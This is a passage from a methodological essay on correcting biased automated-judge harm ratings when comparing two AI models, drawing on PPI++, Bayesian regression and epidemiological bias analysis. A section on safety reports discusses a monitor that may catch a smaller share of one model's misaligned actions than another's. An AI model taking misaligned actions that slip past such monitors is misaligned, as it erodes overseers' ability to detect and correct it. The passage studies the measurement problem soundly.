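Fiedler recommends checking J and ΔJ before trusting a corrected comparison. In biology, ΔJ was −0.289 with an interval far from zero, which was a clear warning sign. In maths, the interval for ΔJ included zero, yet shared correction still indicated with high confidence that two almost equally accurate models differed. The check also requires labels from both models, which undoes much of the reduction in labelling that made sharing attractive.

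For rare harms, ΔJ can be zero even when the judge's errors distort the measured gap between models. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 83% on A and 80% on B, and its false-positive rate is 4% on A and 1% on B. J is 0.79 for both models, so ΔJ is zero, but the judge adds 3 percentage points to the measured gap whatever the true harm rates are. Fiedler treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing, and also recommends reporting the error rates. A developer comparing harm rates should look at the difference in false-positive rates first.

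This study measured correctness, not harm. Both models answered more than 70% of the biology and maths questions correctly, and the judge accepted about half or more of the wrong answers. Error rates that high are impossible at the flag rates in the running example and are weak evidence about harm judges, but a shared correction magnifies a difference in error rates in the same way for harm.

### Modelling the judge's bias statistically

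Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, propose estimating the judge's bias and the difference between models in one calculation. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, use a Bayesian regression in which a score depends on the grader, the model that wrote the response, and the combination of the two. For harm labels, it could take this form:

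log odds of a "harmful" label = baseline + grader + model + (grader and model combined)

The grader term measures how much stricter the judge is than the experts in general. The combined term measures differential error, which is how much stricter the judge is on one model in particular, and the regression gives an interval for that term.

Evaluators can add other terms to the regression, such as response length, to find out why a judge treats two models differently. With several graders, evaluators can also assume that those of the same type are similar, which improves the estimates for graders with few labels. They could make the same assumption about models, and then use the data to help estimate how strongly the judge's error rates on A and B are correlated. Otherwise, a bias analysis has to rely on an assumed correlation.

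All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated scores, so they don't show how large the bias is in real safety judges. Also, bias that cancels on the log-odds scale can still distort the difference between harm rates. If a judge doubled the odds of a "harmful" label for both models, the combined term would be zero, but true harm rates of 2% and 1% would become about 4% and 2%, nearly doubling the gap.

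### When labels are few, borrowed or wrong

These methods all need expert labels, and there may be too few. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) deals with small samples by estimating the harm rate and the judge's error rates together while keeping the error rates within limits. On unsafe responses from the model Alpaca-7B, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with the best existing methods. Setting separate limits according to the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

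Shen and colleagues take their limits from the labels, whereas a bias analysis can also use outside evidence. A wrong limit, like a wrong prior, can leave an error that more data will not remove. They also confirm that the false-positive rate matters most when failures are rare.

If experts have labelled responses from last year's model B but none from the new model A, prediction-powered inference cannot correct A's rate. Fiedler shows that adapting it to use B's labels turns it into shared correction. The developer then has good evidence about the judge's error rates on B but none about how they differ on A, so that difference needs a bias analysis.

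Expert labels can also be wrong, and correcting a judge to match mistaken experts reproduces their mistakes. If 5 of the 13 responses that experts marked harmful in A's sample were really harmless, the PPI++ gap would fall from 1.6 points to about zero. More labels from the same experts would not help if they kept making the same kind of mistake. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and list this assumption among their method's limitations.

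### A bias analysis of the experts

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* shows how to test an imperfect reference standard. Two radiologists agreed on a diagnosis for each head scan, using later scans and the patient's progress where available. By this standard, 201 of 1,419 scans showed a stroke caused by a blocked vessel. The program flagged 119 of these (a sensitivity of 59.2%) and 2 of the other 1,218. The researchers had kept only the agreed diagnoses, so they could not measure how often the radiologists had disagreed. Instead, they calculated how the sensitivity would change if the diagnoses were wrong at various rates.

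The calculation applies the correction formula separately to the scans that the program flagged and those it did not. Suppose the reference standard catches 99% of strokes and wrongly reports a stroke in 3% of the other scans. The true numbers of strokes are then

Flagged scans: (119 − 0.03 × 121) / (0.99 − 0.03) = 120.2

Unflagged scans: (82 − 0.03 × 1,298) / (0.99 − 0.03) = 44.9

The program's sensitivity becomes 120.2 / (120.2 + 44.9), or 72.8%, because nearly half of its 82 apparent misses were not strokes. If the reference standard wrongly reported only 0.1% of the other scans, the corrected sensitivity would be 59.6%.

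The researchers tried nine combinations of error rates, and six were impossible. A reference sensitivity below about 98.3% would imply more strokes among the flagged scans than there were flagged scans. Their probabilistic analysis centred its prior for that sensitivity on 92%, so only 15 of 50,000 draws were possible. They sensibly relied on the fixed combinations instead.

They also concluded that the reference standard must catch more than about 98% of strokes. This holds only if the reference standard's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, which is doubtful because early strokes are often faint on these scans. If the reference standard missed 20 strokes that the program also missed, the program's true sensitivity would be 119 / 221, or 54%. This is lower than the observed figure, and no one could detect the difference from the counts.

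Experts and judges may miss the same harmful responses, such as dangerous instructions that only a chemist would recognise. Comparing the judge with the expert labels would then overestimate the judge's sensitivity. To check, the developer can ask a specialist to relabel a random sample that includes responses neither the judge nor the first experts labelled harmful.

### Which method to use

A developer should usually pay for expert labels first and then decide how much bias analysis is still necessary:

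| Evidence available | What to do |
|---|---|
| Many random labels from both models, reliable experts, and an interval narrow enough for the decision | Correct directly, preferably with PPI++ and each model's own labels |
| No expert labels, or only a published error rate pooled over other models | Run a bias analysis |
| Labels from only one of the two models | Run a bias analysis, using the labels for that model and a prior for the difference |
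| Random labels from both models, but an interval too wide for the decision | Do both, using the labels to update the priors |
| Many labels, but experts who often disagree or a sample that was not random | Do both, with the bias analysis applied to the experts' errors or the sampling |

With 300 expert labels for each model, the developer in the running example should use both PPI++ and the bias analysis. The PPI++ result should come first because it needs no prior on the judge. The bias analysis can then show whether a reasonable prior would narrow the interval enough to settle the decision, or whether the developer should pay for another 400 labels per model.

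## What should a decision-maker be told?

A company choosing between two models needs to know how likely its choice is to be wrong and whether more evidence could change that choice. The company cannot learn either of these from a list of tipping points unless someone has specified how large a difference in harm rates would matter.

### Setting the margin

A decision margin is the smallest true harm gap that would change what the company does. Suppose model A in the running example is the more useful product, and the company expects users to send it a million requests of the tested kind each month. Each extra percentage point in A's harm rate then means 10,000 more harmful responses a month. If managers think A's benefits could justify that many but no more, the margin is 1 point. This arithmetic works only if the test prompts resemble what users send. Severe harms need separate margins,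 because a one-point increase in weapons advice is worse than the same increase in insults.

A margin of zero suits a choice between two models that are equally good in every other way. In other cases it makes tiny gaps matter too much, because with enough responses a gap of 0.1 points will be statistically significant. One comparison can also inform several decisions with different margins. The company might recommend B to new customers if A is worse at all, withhold A if it is more than 1 point worse, and withdraw it from existing customers if it is more than 2 points worse.

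Managers should set the margin before anyone runs the analysis, for the same reason that analysts set the priors beforehand. A manager who already knows that the corrected gap is 1.8 points can choose a margin of 2 and release the model, or a margin of 1.5 and withhold it, and defend either choice.

They should also decide how sure they need to be. Let p be the probability that the true gap exceeds the margin, c the cost of withholding A when it is acceptable, and d the cost of releasing A when it is not. Withholding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and releasing has an expected cost of p × d. Withholding is therefore the cheaper choice when

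p > c / (c + d)

If a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong withholding, the company should withhold A whenever p is above 20%. This rule is only a guide, because it treats every excess over the margin as equally bad. To use it, though, managers have to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other, and the resulting threshold is seldom 95%.

### One page for the running example

Suppose the company has the flag rates but no expert labels yet. The first part of the page states the decision and what would overturn it:

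| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Withhold model A if its true harm rate is more than 1 point above model B's |
| Assumptions | Expert judgment defines harm, and the judge catches about 80% of each model's harmful responses |
| Observed harm gap | 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 4.3, chance only) |
| Tipping point for false positives | The true gap is 1 point if the judge wrongly flags 3.3% of A's harmless responses and 1% of B's, a difference of 2.3 points |
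| Tipping point for sensitivity | The true gap is 1 point if the judge catches 80% of A's harmful responses but only 39% of B's, with a false-positive rate of 1% on both |
| Evidence on real differences | None for these two models. In the closest published check, by Timm and colleagues, the false-positive rate on one model was between 1.6 and 4.6 points higher than on three others |

The second part gives the corrected gap under each prior. The neutral prior is the one already simulated. Running the same program with the sceptical prior, which doubles the typical odds of a false flag on A, gives approximately the second row:

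| Prior | Corrected gap, in points | 95% simulation interval | Chance gap is above 0 | Above 1 point | Above 2 points | Draws discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.7 | 1.3 to 5.9 | 99.7% | 98% | 92% | 23% |
| Sceptical | 1.8 | −1.7 to 5.0 | 83% | 67% | 47% | 33% |

The last column matters most for the sceptical prior. Before the flags were counted, this prior gave a 26% chance that false positives alone could explain the gap. In the simulation, only about one in six stored gaps is zero or negative, even with chance included. Much of this drop comes from discarding draws in which the judge wrongly flags more than 6% of A's harmless responses, which A's flag rate makes impossible. Reporting that a third of the draws failed tells the reader that the sceptical prior fits these data poorly and that its results depend on the part of the prior that was kept.

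Most managers will read only a few sentences, which could be these:

> The judge flagged 6% of model A's responses as harmful and 3% of model B's, but no expert has checked its labels. If it wrongly flags harmless responses about equally often for both models, there is a 98% chance that A exceeds our limit of one extra harmful response per hundred. If it tends to do so twice as often for A, the chance is 67%.

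Averaging the two figures to 82% would be a mistake because it would hide the reason they differ, which is a fact about the judge that the company could check.

### Choosing the words

Lash and colleagues recommend stating the assumptions at the start of any interpretation and repeating them wherever the result appears, for example with the phrase "given the methods used and the assumptions of the analysis". They want analysts to present every bias analysis they completed, not just the interesting ones, with details in an online supplement if space is short. They also ask for one worked calculation, so that readers can see how the data and equation produce the result.

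They advise against saying that a bias analysis settles whether a bias explains a result, since nobody can verify the assumptions. A bias analysis is supposed to reduce overconfidence, and it fails if readers become overconfident about the corrected figure instead. Some statements can still be firm, for example that the judge wrongly flagged at most 60 of B's 2,000 responses, because it flagged only 60.

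The table applies this advice to sentences that a developer might write about the running example:

| Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|
| Model A is twice as harmful as model B. | The judge flagged twice as many of A's responses as of B's. |
| Our bias analysis confirms that A is more harmful. | If the judge's error rates are similar for both models, as the neutral prior assumes, there is a 98% chance that A is more than 1 point worse. |
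| We ruled out judge error as an explanation. | Judge error could explain the whole gap if the false-positive rate were about 3 points higher on A. We have not measured it on either model. |
| The difference is not robust to judge error. | Under the sceptical prior, the chance that A is more than 1 point worse falls from 98% to 67%. |
| A limitation is that automated judges sometimes make mistakes. | A false-positive rate 2.3 points higher on A would bring the gap down to our margin. |

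The last poor example is the most common in practice. Lash and colleagues complain that journal reviewers and editors too readily excuse a study's flaws if researchers admit them in the discussion. They think reviewers and editors have to demand bias analysis, because researchers gain little by casting doubt on their own conclusions. A developer with a model to sell has even less to gain, so the managers who approve a release, or the customers and regulators who rely on the comparison, will probably have to ask for the page.

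Decision-makers should also ask for the code. Lash and colleagues encourage analysts to publish their data and code. If the data must stay private, they encourage analysts to offer to rerun the analysis with changes that other people suggest and to report the results in full.

### How a bias analysis can mislead

A page like this can look rigorous and still be wrong. In *Bias Analysis Gone Bad*, Lash, Ahern and colleagues (2021) examined three published bias analyses that fell short of good practice, one for each of the common kinds of bias. They don't accuse the analysts of bad motives and think most misuse is unintentional, although unfamiliar methods also make it easier to mislead readers deliberately.

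The three analyses had similar faults. They lacked a clear bias model, a worked example and computer code. They also used poorly chosen values for the bias parameters and did little to establish how uncertain the bias was. A reader can look for each of these faults without special training.

The first test of an analysis is whether a reader can reproduce one of its numbers. In the running example, a single correction at the centre of the neutral prior gives 3.8 points, close to the simulation's 3.7. If a published analysis doesn't give enough information for such a calculation, the reader can't tell what its authors did.

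The next test is whether the assumed error rates are possible given the data. The study of alcohol and breast cancer would have failed this test, because most of the error rates drawn from its prior were impossible. To apply the test to a judge, the reader only has to check whether the assumed false-positive rate is higher than either model's flag rate.

It is harder to tell whether the analyst explored enough uncertainty, because a large number of simulations can look thorough when it isn't. In the biosecurity study, for example, judge error was the same for every model in each of the 10,000 simulations. Knowing what the analyst allowed to vary is more useful than knowing how many simulations were run.

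An analysis can pass all these tests and still be selective. Lash and colleagues warn that analysts who choose biases by their expected direction will reach biased conclusions, so they advise including any bias that may be large, whatever its direction. For example, the maker of model A could publish a sound analysis of how often the judge wrongly flags A's refusals as harmful, but never mention that the judge may also miss some of A's harmful responses. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* finds little existing guidance on choosing biases, and starts from the assumptions behind the main analysis and how each might fail. In a model comparison, those assumptions include that the judge has the same error rates for both models, that the expert labels are correct, and that the test prompts resemble real requests.

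### How a cancer agency handles bias

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has more experience than any AI company in drawing public conclusions from flawed measurements. Its Monographs programme brings experts together to judge whether substances, occupations and habits can cause cancer. IARC has also published a book on how to assess bias in the studies these experts review.

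IARC's *Information bias*, a chapter on mismeasurement, notes that these experts would seldom have access to a study's raw data, so it concentrates on methods that need only published results. It also gives a medical example of differential error. Women who work night shifts may be less likely to attend breast screening, so doctors may miss more of their cancers, and night work would look safer than it is.

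Checklists are a common alternative to bias analysis. IARC's *Study reporting considerations to facilitate quantitative bias assessment* cites a review of 62 tools for assessing the risk of bias in studies of exposures. Almost half produce a quality score, but none can quantify the direction or size of the bias. The chapter recommends that researchers replace general remarks about limitations with calculations, and includes a table of what a study must report so that outsiders can do the calculations.

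IARC describes two ways to combine several biases that affect one study. An expert can calculate a bound on their joint effect, but a bound does not easily allow for biases that offset each other. Alternatively, the expert can correct for each bias in turn to get a single best estimate under stated bias parameters, and then give those parameters probability distributions. In the worked example, a study of opium and bladder cancer, the experts consider mismeasured opium use, unmeasured third factors and the selection of participants.

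A bound may be enough for IARC's purpose, since its experts ask whether an agent causes cancer at all. A company with a 1-point margin also needs the best estimate, because its decision depends on the size of the gap. Agencies that advise health services on which treatments to fund are in a similar position. According to *Unmeasured confounding in nonrandomized studies*, they increasingly receive evidence from non-randomised studies, and have criticised it heavily because unmeasured confounders may distort the results.

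### What AI safety reports disclose

Outside readers of a company's safety report are in much the same position as IARC's experts. These readers see harm rates and perhaps a description of the judge, but not the models' responses.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives readers reason to suspect that the monitor misses a larger share of misaligned actions by Astra than by GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives enough figures to calculate a tipping point, since it reports 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol from equal numbers of tasks. Assuming every flag is correct, the two models misbehaved equally often if the monitor caught 2.1 times as large a share of Sol's misaligned actions as of Astra's, for instance 80% of Sol's and 37% of Astra's. The ratio of the flag rates has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.4 to 3.2, so catching 80% of Sol's and 56% of Astra's would be enough to make the difference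 statistically insignificant.

A full bias analysis would also require estimates of how many flags are false and how sensitive the monitor is to each model's misaligned actions. Experts could find the false flags in a few days by reviewing all 107. Measuring sensitivity would be much harder, because a random sample of 1,000 unflagged tasks might not contain a single misaligned action. OpenAI would have to collect misaligned actions by each model from tests in which they are more common, and count how many the monitor catches. Even then, the monitor might perform differently on the rarer misaligned actions that occur outside those tests.

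FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* reports judge error separately by model, but gives sensitivity for only two of the four models it checked. An analyst would need the judge's sensitivity on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to compare them. Ranking the newer models on the leaderboard would also require labels from those models.

To run a bias analysis, a reader needs the number of responses and flags for each model, along with a two-by-two table comparing expert labels with the judge's labels. The reader also needs to know how the labelled responses were chosen for each model. Following Fiedler's advice to report the judge's error rates for each model would cover most of this. The reader also needs to know whether the judge or its instructions changed between the two models' tests.

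### Choosing the next step

Lash and colleagues see little use in general calls for more research, but point out that a bias analysis shows which missing measurement matters most. In the running example, that measurement is the false-positive rate on A, because that is where the neutral and sceptical priors differ.

The cheapest way to check the judge's flags is to have experts review all 180 flagged responses. This would show how many of each model's flags are false, which a random sample of 180 responses would estimate poorly. The number of harmful responses the judge missed would remain uncertain.

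Suppose the experts confirm 100 of A's 120 flags and 48 of B's 60. If the judge catches 80% of each model's harmful responses, A produced 125 harmful responses and B produced 60, so the gap is about 3.3 points. For the gap to be only 1 point, B would have to have produced 105, and the judge would have to have caught only 46% of them while still catching 80% of A's. Unless there is some reason to expect such a large difference in sensitivity, the company can stop the analysis there.

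If the experts confirm only 70 of A's flags and 50 of B's, the same calculation gives 87.5 and 62.5 harmful responses, a gap of about 1.3 points. A sensitivity of 74% on B instead of 80% would reduce the gap to the margin, and chance alone could explain that six-point shortfall in sensitivity. The company would then have to pay experts to search the unflagged responses for missed harms. The search would be slow because a random sample of 300 unflagged responses from either model would contain only a few missed harms.

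In that case, improving the judge may be a better use of money. If 50 of A's 120 flags are false and most of those false flags are on long refusals, the developer can rewrite the judge's instructions to handle refusals and rerun it on all 4,000 responses. This costs far less than thousands of expert labels, although experts must then check the new judge on responses not used to improve it.

More evidence is worth collecting only if it could change the decision. With a threshold of 20%, the company should withhold A under both priors, because the chances that A exceeds the margin are 98% and 67%. A moderate number of labels might not change that decision. In the earlier illustration with 300 expert labels per model, PPI++ gave a gap of 1.6 points with an interval from −0.8 to 3.9. Treating this result as a rough statement of probability still leaves about a 70% chance that A exceeds the margin.

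A company that will withhold a model only if it is 90% sure of excess harm would withhold A under the neutral prior but release it under the sceptical prior, so the expert review is worth paying for before the decision. If the launch date cannot move, the company could release A to a small group of users first and have experts label a random sample of its responses to them.
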